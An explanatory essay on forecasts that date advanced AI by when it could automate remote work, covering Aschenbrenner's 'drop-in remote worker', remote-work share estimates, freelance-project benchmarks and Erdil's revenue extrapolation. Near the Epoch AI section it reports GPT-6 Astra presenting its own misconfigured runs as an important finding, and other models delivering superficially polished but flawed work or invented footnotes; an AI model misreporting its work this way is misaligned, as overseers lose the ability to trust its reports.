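# The "drop-in remote worker" and the full automation of remote work in AI forecasts

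## What remote work is and why forecasters use it as a target

In AI forecasts, remote work means work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, such as preparing a tax return. Several forecasters now date the arrival of advanced AI by when it could do this work, rather than by when it will match human intelligence, which has no agreed definition. Their answers differ by decades, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are not all predicting the same event.

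Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would look much like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee would. He then launched a hedge fund named after the series. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that the fund shrank to about $10 billion in July 2026 after chip stocks fell and margin calls came in, a loss that reflects the fund's leverage more than the quality of the forecast.

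Three more forecasters come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies trends in AI. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were researchers there, but all three have left. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, starting with white-collar jobs (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Its main products are simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described Google's talks to license its technology and hire some of its staff. Google has since completed the hiring deal, and Besiroglu has been at Google DeepMind since August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购*, 2026). These forecasters therefore went on to build tools for automating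 the work whose automation they had forecast. That may bear on how readers judge their forecasts, though Erdil's dates were late by the standards of the field and would have done little to promote such a business.

### Three claims that sound like one

An accountant at a small firm might spend four days a week keeping ledgers, preparing returns and answering clients' emails. She might spend the fifth visiting clients, counting the stock in their warehouses and going through their paper records.

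If her firm could hire an AI agent the way it hires a remote employee, it would give the agent a login, the client files and a few months of correspondence, and the agent would do the four days of desk work without someone checking every step. This could happen in accountancy while AI still failed at editing films or negotiating contracts, so we could infer little about remote work as a whole from one successful hire.

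A much larger claim is that AI can do all remote work, including the desk work of every occupation. The date depends on the hardest remote tasks, because AI will be able to do the easy ones long before. Our accountant would still have her fifth day, which she spends on visits. Perhaps she would spend the whole week on visits, and the firm would need fewer accountants.

Even when AI can do all remote work, it won't actually do it all until firms buy it, clients trust it, regulators allow it, and someone builds enough computing capacity to run it. For example, if the law requires a qualified person to sign an audit, years could pass after AI becomes able to do audits before it does them.

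Aschenbrenner shifts from the first of these ideas to the second. *Situational Awareness* describes a single agent joining a company, then firms dropping in such agents to automate every job that could be done remotely. He does distinguish what the agents can do from whether they are used, and accepts that social choices or regulation could slow the rollout in medicine and law.

The best-known forecasting question on the subject is when AI will be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from that year between Erdil, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and colleagues, gives forecast dates for this. The wording was evidently easy to misread, since one comment under the dialogue points out that the forecast is for when the jobs are automatable, not when they are automated. Another comment lists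 three separate milestones: AI able to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023, AI able to do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, and AI actually doing them. Its writer expected the first two within the same year and the third later.

The question in the dialogue was also about *jobs*, whereas other forecasts are about *tasks*. Our accountant's job is not fully remote, so the 2023 question excludes it, but a forecast about tasks would still include her desk work. How much this matters depends on how many people have jobs that are only partly remote.

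### How much work is remote

The standard estimate dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know how much of the economy could continue under lockdown. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and these jobs accounted for 46% of wages.

Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, to work out which jobs can be done from home. O*NET holds survey answers from workers in almost 1,000 occupations, typically about 25 people per occupation on each question. Dingel and Neiman picked fifteen conditions that would each rule out working from home, such as most respondents working outdoors every day, the average respondent using email less than once a month, or handling and moving objects being very important to the job. They counted every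 occupation that met none of these conditions as doable from home, then weighted each occupation by the number of people in it. By this measure, 100% of computer and mathematical jobs could be done from home, compared with 88% of business and financial jobs, 5% of healthcare practitioner jobs and 0% of construction jobs.

Dingel and Neiman call their 37% figure an upper bound because their method ignores factors that make working from home difficult but not impossible. It also produces some odd classifications, counting childcare workers, preschool teachers and couriers as able to work from home, but not travel agents or tax examiners. Schoolteachers affect the total most. The method classes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. In 2018, before the pandemic, fewer than a quarter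 of full-time workers did any work from home on an average day.

O*NET breaks each occupation down into specific tasks. In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read the description of each task and label it as remote or in-person. He checked a small random sample by hand and found the labels accurate. By this count, 34% of tasks are remote, which is close to the older estimate. But only 13% of occupations had all of their five most important tasks labelled remote. The share rose to 18% when he counted only the top three.

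Barnett was surprised by the gap and attributes it to the studies' different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue in an emergency, while he wanted to know which tasks an AI with control of a computer might soon take over. In 2020 people accepted versions of services that they would have turned down a year earlier, such as medical appointments by video and school lessons on laptops. A job that can be done from home for a few months, even poorly, counts as one that can continue in an emergency, but it may include a lot of work that nobody would choose to do through a screen.

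The two figures also differ because the 37% is a share of jobs, so occupations with more workers count for more, while Barnett's 13% is a share of occupations. His article describes both as shares of occupations, which makes them look more comparable than they are. His test is also stricter, since one in-person task among the top five disqualifies an occupation. If remote tasks were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of occupations would pass, because 0.34 to the fifth power is about 0.005. The actual figure is 13%, so remote tasks clearly cluster in certain occupations. Even so, if occupations have roughly equal numbers of tasks, those that pass can hold at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, so well over half of all remote tasks are in occupations that, like the accountant's, also include important in-person work.

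### Why forecasters chose it, and what can go wrong

The obvious alternative targets are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. People use "AGI" for anything from a very good chatbot to a machine that outdoes every expert. Aschenbrenner complains that others have lowered the bar for the term, but his own chapter equates AGI with an AI that could do his friends' jobs, one that could do an AI researcher's work, and one that could do basically all cognitive jobs. These could arrive years apart. To make the last one concrete, he refers to jobs that could be done remotely.

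"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Defining it by its effects is sensible if those are what one cares about, but nobody could confirm that AI had met the definition until the changes were well under way. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra and colleagues answered the remote-jobs question, which the dialogue presents as one way of making transformative AI precise. They also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as today. By the time anyone could observe that, a forecast would be no use as a warning. The moderator considered both questions very imperfect proxies for the risks of AI, but good enough to show where the three disagreed.

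Remote work also appeals to forecasters because it needs no robots. Barnett studied it because general-purpose robotics had lagged behind language and vision. Software assistants were already in wide use, while a robot able to clean an ordinary suburban house still looked years away. A forecast about all human work has to predict progress in robotics too, which a forecast about remote work can leave out.

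But the line between remote and physical work moves. Video consultations turned part of a doctor's job into remote work within weeks, and our accountant's stock count would become more or less remote if a warehouse hand walked the aisles with a phone camera. New remote tasks also appear. Somebody may have to review the returns that AI agents prepare, for example, and that job hardly existed in 2023. If the target includes every new remote task, it moves further away as AI advances. The 2023 dialogue avoided this by counting only the jobs that were fully remote at the time. That gives the question a definite answer, but the list will describe the economy less well each year.

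Many jobs mix remote tasks with tasks that must be done in person. An AI that could do every remote task would do all the work of some occupations and part of the work of many more, and Barnett's figures suggest that most of the affected work is in the second group. He sees automation as a steady expansion of the set of tasks that machines can do, and thinks that whole occupations rarely disappear at once. This is a good reason to state the target in terms of tasks. Jobs are easier to picture and count, but a forecast about fully remote jobs leaves out most of the people whose work would change.

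Remote work is also an attractive target because remote workers already do their jobs through a screen. They receive and send messages and files, and an AI can do the same, so an employer can compare their work directly. Employers can't make this comparison for a nurse or a plumber. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that uses this kind of comparison, judging AI's work on whole projects against a professional's.

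However, the work a remote worker sends back is only part of what an employer pays for. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or talked to the team. The same person is quite useful a month later. Much of what a worker learns in that month is tacit, such as which client pays late, whose approval matters, and whether a strange number is a mistake or normal for that business. A test made of self-contained projects has to include such knowledge in the instructions or do without it, and either way the test is easier than the job. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, which leaves forecasters without an obvious trend to extend, so he uses revenue instead. Being able to compare an AI directly with a remote worker is therefore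 an advantage in principle, but it is hard to use in practice. An employer could make the comparison properly by keeping an agent on for six months, but that is slow, and few employers would publish the result.

The 99% threshold adds to the difficulty. A critic of short timelines, commenting under *AI Timelines*, gave the example of software projects that would take a skilled person a week. The commenter conceded that such projects might make up less than 1% of remote jobs, but argued that jobs requiring at least that much ability surely make up more. If so, an AI that cannot remember what it tried days earlier, or explore and backtrack over several days, would miss the threshold however well it did on shorter work. The forecast date for automating 90% of remote jobs could be years earlier.

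The last reason is the economic value of remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and by applying Dingel and Neiman's 46% to that share, Erdil estimated that US jobs that people could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowered this to about $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs. Dingel and Neiman also found this pattern, with such jobs making up under 25% of the total in Mexico and Turkey but over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. AI that could do work worth anything close to this would have a major economic effect, whatever people called it. The estimate could be too high because it includes the full salaries of teachers and others whose jobs count as remote only by pandemic standards, or too low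 because it leaves out the hours that doctors and site managers spend at a keyboard.

If a small part of remote work matters more than all the rest, though, economic weight may be the wrong thing to watch. Aschenbrenner considers an AI that can automate AI research "enough", because millions of automated researchers would then quickly remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. Cotra took the related position in the 2023 dialogue that developers could speed up AI research with systems trained specifically for machine-learning engineering, even if those systems adapted to unfamiliar work less well than people do. On this view, the acceleration that forecasters most want warning of would begin before all remote work was automated.

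Erdil doubts that AI research can be automated so far ahead of other remote work. He argues that a researcher's job, beyond the coding and the reasoning about results, is as messy as other jobs, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He concedes that his arguments here "are not very strong". The answer depends partly on what researchers do all day, and it determines how useful the target is. If Erdil is right, both will be automated at about the same time, and remote work is a fair marker for both. If Cotra and Aschenbrenner are right, a forecaster who wants early warning should watch for the automation of the AI laboratories' own staff before that of other remote workers, such as accountants.

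## Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker and how close AI has come

Aschenbrenner defines the drop-in remote worker by what it would do at a company. It would go through onboarding like a new employee, message colleagues on Slack, use the firm's software, and finish big projects alone that would take a person weeks. An employer could check most of this definition, but he forecasts only something that "looks a lot like" it, so people could still disagree at the deadline about whether the forecast had come true.

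### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner reaches his date by extending a trend in AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of "effective compute". This is the computation used to train a model, scaled up to account for better algorithms. An algorithm that gives the same performance with a tenth of the computation adds one OOM, as would using ten times as much computation.

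His baseline is the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), both OpenAI language models. GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on their exams. OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computation to train GPT-4, which is 3.5 to 4 OOMs. *Situational Awareness* attributes another 1 to 2 OOMs to better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Aschenbrenner compares the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler.

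Aschenbrenner expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. The computation used to train leading models had been growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, and algorithms had been improving at a similar rate. His best data on algorithms come from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition, which covers 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI's estimate for language models is similar but less certain.

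Half an OOM a year from each source adds up to 4 OOMs over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's headline figure of 100,000-fold, or 5 OOMs, is ten times that. To reach it, developers would have to beat the trend, for instance by building a training cluster that costs over $100 billion. Aschenbrenner considers such a cluster plausible and one costing tens of billions, which would add 2 OOMs, very likely.

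With 5 more orders of magnitude, a lab that took three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner reasons that if the last jump of this size took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-schooler, the next should produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He concedes that comparing models with people is "difficult and flawed".

### What a smarter chatbot would still lack

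Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had most of the intelligence that many jobs need, but that its design stopped it from using that intelligence. He calls removing such limits "unhobbling". For example, early chatbots had to answer maths problems with the first thing they produced. He estimates that letting them work through the steps in writing helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. He names three further changes that would turn a chatbot into a drop-in worker.

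One is onboarding, which means giving the model the background that a new hire picks up in the first month. Aschenbrenner suggests supplying it through a very long context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. Context windows had already grown from about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A drop-in worker also has to reason for much longer than GPT-4 could. *Situational Awareness* treats each token as a word of thought and assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, or 240,000 tokens a week. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens, equal to a few minutes' thought. Thousands of tokens would equal about half an hour, tens of thousands half a working day, and hundreds of thousands a working week. He equates millions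 with several months, but at his rates one million is only about four weeks, so several months would take two or three million. The weeks-long project in his definition would take at least about half a million.

The last change is computer use. The model would see a screen and work the mouse and keyboard, so it could join calls, send emails and use the same programs as human workers.

Aschenbrenner expects the economic effect to arrive suddenly, like a sonic boom. Until the drop-in worker exists, firms have to do tedious work to get value from AI, such as changing their procedures and connecting their software. The small accountancy firm might plan to spend two years linking a chatbot to its ledgers. If an agent that could log in and read the ledgers came out after one year, the firm would abandon the project and use the agent instead. If many firms did this at once, the value they got from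 AI would jump.

He attaches serious caveats to this. Developers were running out of internet text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had used over 15 trillion tokens, while a common collection of web pages holds about 30 trillion after simple deduplication, and repeating the same text many times stops helping. Aschenbrenner sees a "very real chance" that progress stalls because of this, although he guesses that the labs will find a way around it. Unhobbling might also fall short and leave us with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. But a breakthrough could also bring the date forward.

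### Where the argument is weakest

Aschenbrenner gives no number for the step from chatbot to coworker. He admits that unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as compute, and lists examples of gains instead. With software that helped it plan and act, GPT-4 solved 14–23% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, up from about 2%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw results on its own agent tasks rise from 5% to nearly 40% with the same underlying model. Each figure applies to only one test, so we can't combine them to measure how far a model is from doing an accountant's desk work.

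He comes closest to giving an exchange rate between thinking and training when he draws on experiments with the board game Hex that Jones published in 2021. In Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking during play made up for 1 OOM less training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which office projects usually lack. Aschenbrenner's examples do show large gains from the same underlying models, which is a good reason to expect agents, and a forecast that left out unhobbling would have been worse. But the examples are a poor basis for predicting when agents will be good enough.

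A related worry is that answering questions at PhD level does not make a model a reliable worker. An exam question comes with everything needed to answer it, whereas an accountant at work has to notice that a figure looks wrong before anyone asks about it. Errors also accumulate over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never goes back to fix a mistake, has only a 36% chance of completing fifty steps without an error. Aschenbrenner replies that people make mistakes too, and finish long projects because they check their work. He thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, might teach models to do the same. Whether it does depends largely on whether models can recognise when their own work is bad.

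Aschenbrenner also moves between forecasting the automation of AI research and forecasting the automation of all remote jobs. If automated researchers are needed to overcome the last obstacles, as he suggests, remote work in general will be automated after AI research, but he doesn't estimate how long after. His description of the drop-in worker is more specific than either forecast, which makes it a better basis for scoring him at the end of 2027.

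### Tests on real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the claim about remote jobs in general. Its 240 projects are mostly samples of past work bought from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

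In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about plus or minus five percentage points, far too small to account for the rise.

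Part of the rise comes from changes to the test set-up rather than from better models. In the original tests, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The newer agents could spend $50, except Fable 5, which could spend $150 because its tokens cost more. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A separate AI critic reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, but it published no scores for older models under the new conditions, so the set-up's share of the sixfold increase is unknown.

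Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more fairly, since both ran under the new conditions apart from the budget. Fable 5 did almost twice as well, which suggests real and rapid improvement between models, even if the headline rise exaggerates it. Anthropic has since released the stronger Fable 5.2, so the July scores no longer reflect the best AI.

The index covers an unusual mix of remote work, with a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio. It leaves out anything that involves dealing with a client, as well as back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily judge on their web platform. An agent could therefore become an excellent bookkeeper without scoring much higher. The index is better evidence about whether AI can automate all remote jobs than about whether a firm could hire an agent for a particular job.

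### Why GDPval gives a rosier picture

AI looks much closer to human level on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many US occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it. The same model's best score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is 2.5%.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the two benchmarks' tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as specific kinds of work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. A freelance project on their index may require an agent to model a building in specialist software, produce matching images and package the files correctly. In the early tests, nearly half of the failed projects were of amateurish quality, and over a third were incomplete. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article,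 blames a more general problem with benchmarks. Developers want tests they can run quickly and often, which favours clean tasks with a definite end, but ordinary work is messier.

For office work such as the accountant's, AI's ability probably lies between the two results. GDPval's mix of tasks is closer to her work, but she also has to find out what needs doing, do all of it, and take responsibility for the result.

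### The three ingredients by late 2026

Of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients, computer use has improved most obviously, since models in 2024 could hardly operate a computer. It was still poor in February 2026, when Ho asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. Anthropic's Claude struggled to copy the text, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied it but made up the footnotes. Ho also cites METR's finding that the tasks AI could manage through a visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in METR's main tests. A model that could handle a five-hour software task might therefore handle only a three-minute task that involved clicking through menus.

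Results have improved since then. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An employee who failed at more than a quarter of such tasks would still need close supervision.

Models can also work for much longer. One test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which models' responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The best models can therefore work far longer than the few minutes of useful thought that Aschenbrenner attributed to GPT-4, but the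 test covers a single day's work and his definition requires weeks.

Task length may not be the main obstacle. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's token table, which ranks work by how long a person would need to think about it. More thinking time helps only if the model has the necessary skill and can detect its own errors.

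There is good evidence that models often can't tell whether work is acceptable. The Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. The judge was far too generous to newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%. One project asked GPT-5.5 to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see the problem, but an AI judge that struggles with 3D software would miss it.

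Epoch AI saw the same weakness when it tried AI on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher could also set the limit too low, but a careful one would look into the missing answers before writing them up.

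Onboarding seems to have advanced least. In February Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 earlier Epoch AI articles to learn from and asked it to write a new one from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the draft still had so many errors and awkward passages that Ho would rather have started again. In October Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, and it produced a cluttered chart that didn't match their simple style. Aschenbrenner hoped that a long context would solve onboarding by giving the model the relevant material. Both models had such material but failed to learn from it what a new colleague would have.

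### How close this is to a drop-in worker

The October tests scored models against the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier requirements and a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

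Fable 5.2 did better a month later, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. This result slightly understates the models' abilities, because Epoch AI had already dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

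Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition explicitly excludes most jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them, so a model could come close to meeting it and still do a job badly.

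The charting task also bears on Aschenbrenner's sonic boom. Epoch AI gets little benefit from a model that meets most of its requirements and much more from one that meets them all, so the value of AI on a single task can jump. But Epoch AI handed charting over to AI while its other tasks still needed people. If most firms automate one task at a time like this, the jumps will come at different times and the total value will rise fairly smoothly. The boom requires an agent to become good enough at most of a job at once, and the uneven abilities of current models make that less likely.

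Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2027, is still a year away. In February 2026 Ho gave even odds that AI would be able to rebuild one of Epoch AI's interactive websites by late 2027, publish an article by mid-2028 and write one by around the end of 2028. Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours, and rebuilding the website would take a person several days. Ho picked tasks that were difficult for AI, and models have improved quickly since, so these dates may prove too late. But by the end of 2027 Aschenbrenner's worker would have to handle projects that last weeks, in a company whose habits it had learned on the job.

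## When Epoch AI researchers expect remote work to be automated

In the November 2023 dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a median forecast for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). All three were forecasting what AI could do, not when firms would use it.

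### Why the 2023 dates were so far apart

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train a capable enough AI, and when developers could afford it. They disagreed mainly about the amount. Cotra expected labs to be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single training run within three or four years. After that, further growth would need new chip factories and data centres, and would slow down. She saw about a 25% chance that AI could be a drop-in replacement for 99% of remote jobs by then, while Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen before growth slowed. Cotra was more cautious because models still learned unfamiliar things poorly, and because useful products had arrived later than she expected.

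Erdil gave this kind of model an even chance of capturing most of what matters. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to such an AI and expected a much longer wait. His forecast therefore had a very long tail, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. His median of 40 years was a compromise between these two views, and he said he based it on intuition about what odds he would accept in a bet.

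He thought that along the way AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but models reached that standard in less than two, in July 2025. He also expected that AI during this period would be excellent at some things but keep failing strangely at others, which would stop it from replacing workers throughout the economy. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index fit that prediction so far.

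### Extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue

By April 2025 Erdil had halved his median to about 20 years, with about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within 10 years. He had also changed the event he was forecasting, and now measured progress by revenue, which depends on firms buying AI. In 2023 he had expected that even perfect digital copies of productive people would take years to transform the economy, because people would be slow to use them. If he still expected such a delay, he had moved his date for when AI would be *able* to do the work more than 20 years earlier.

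He estimates that the world pays $20 trillion a year for work people could do from home, and he takes that figure as his target. He measures progress towards it by the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both AI labs and large technology companies. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That revenue would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion.

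If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, that would take 7 to 8 years. But Erdil points out that since early 2023 the company had been adding a fairly constant $20 billion or so of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace it would need about 250 years, which he considers much too pessimistic. He chooses a path in between, where the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1/0.7, or 1.43 years, and the seventh takes 8.5 years. All seven together take about 26 years.

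Erdil supports the slowdown with the example of internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. He accepts that the exact figure of 30% affects the date, but wrongly argues that any slowdown would still put it decades away. If the first doubling still takes one year, a 20% slowdown per doubling gives 15 years and a 10% slowdown gives just under 10. His median of 20 years matches a slowdown of about 25%, so the forecast depends heavily on a number for which he has little evidence.

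NVIDIA has since reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $463 billion at an annual rate. The three paths compare as follows.

| Path from January 2025 | Time to reach $20 trillion | Annualised revenue expected by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 7–8 years | $450–530 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | About 26 years | About $450 billion |
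| Constant dollar increase | About 250 years | About $300 billion |

NVIDIA's revenue is now far above the straight line, but the other two paths are still too close together to tell which one it is following. Its growth rate is more informative. Revenue grew by 103% in the latest year, whereas the slowing path implies growth of about 62% by now. However, growth had dropped to about 62% the year before and then recovered, so one good year is weak evidence that the slowdown won't come. If revenue kept growing at its latest rate, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032.

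A commenter under Sharmake's repost of Erdil's essay gives a more concrete reason to expect a slowdown than the history of the internet. The commenter argues that AI computing has grown so fast because chip factories switched from other customers to AI companies, and expects this to run out between 2027 and 2033. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%. If that was right, switching the rest to AI would allow just over four doublings at constant prices. The remaining three would need new factories or higher prices.

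Forecasters who expect earlier dates have also begun to use revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, though they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their target is also much closer than the automation of all remote work, so they extrapolate less far.

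### Does AI have to earn the whole wage bill?

Another commenter under the repost objects that NVIDIA's sales measure investment in AI rather than the work AI does. Companies can buy chips for years in the hope of automating work that AI never learns to do.

Remote work could also be fully automated while the AI industry earns far less than the wages it replaces. Suppose the accountant's firm pays her $60,000 a year for desk work, and an agent could do it all for $6,000. The firm could automate her work, and the AI industry would earn a tenth of her wage. If all remote work became this cheap, the industry could automate it while earning $2 trillion a year. NVIDIA's annual revenue would reach that in about two years at its latest growth rate, or by 2031 if growth slows along Erdil's path.

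Revenue probably wouldn't fall that far, because cheaper work attracts more customers. Clients who now see their accounts once a year might want them every week. But NVIDIA receives only part of what customers pay for AI, which lowers the threshold again. AI could also earn $20 trillion partly from services that no employee provided before, leaving some remote work unautomated. Erdil told Patel that people pay trillions for oil without this transforming the world economy, so high revenue doesn't prove that a technology is close to transforming everything. The same objection applies to using revenue to estimate when remote work will be fully automated.

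The $20 trillion threshold makes most sense if AI labour costs about as much as human labour. Erdil thinks that at first it will.

### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil's reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, but very little time to improve arithmetic. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the remaining tasks. To automate all remote work, AI would then need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now.

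Erdil measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ per second. He assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 8 billion brains do about 10²⁵. AI would therefore have about ten times as much computation as all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, the equivalent of 4 million brains.

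But this includes every brain in the world, even those of children and farmers, though his premise concerns only remote workers. If a tenth of the world's population did remote work for 40 hours a week, and the chips ran all the time, AI would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP per second. That is about 50 times the 2024 total, while matching all human brains would take about 2,000 times. If the stock of chips doubled every year, it would reach the lower figure in under six years and the higher one in 11. The estimate for a single brain could also be far off in either direction, and Erdil accepts that AI may use computation more or less efficiently than people do. His calculation is a good reason to think chips could be scarce when AI first becomes able to do most remote work, but we can't use it to determine whether that will happen in 2032 or 2045.

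Erdil also looks at AI revenue per chip, which in early 2025 was about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard NVIDIA chip) or its equivalent. That was close to world output per person, and revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although models had improved enormously. He concludes that AI was not vastly more productive than an ordinary worker. But revenue is a poor measure of productivity here, because if several companies sell equally good agents, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, however much they save customers.

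### Whether AI could speed up its own development

Kokotajlo's early date depends on AI speeding up AI research. In 2023 he thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster if it had AI engineers that did a remote colleague's job at ten times the speed. Better software would then produce better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. This could lead to a software-only singularity, a rapid acceleration in AI progress without matching growth in hardware.

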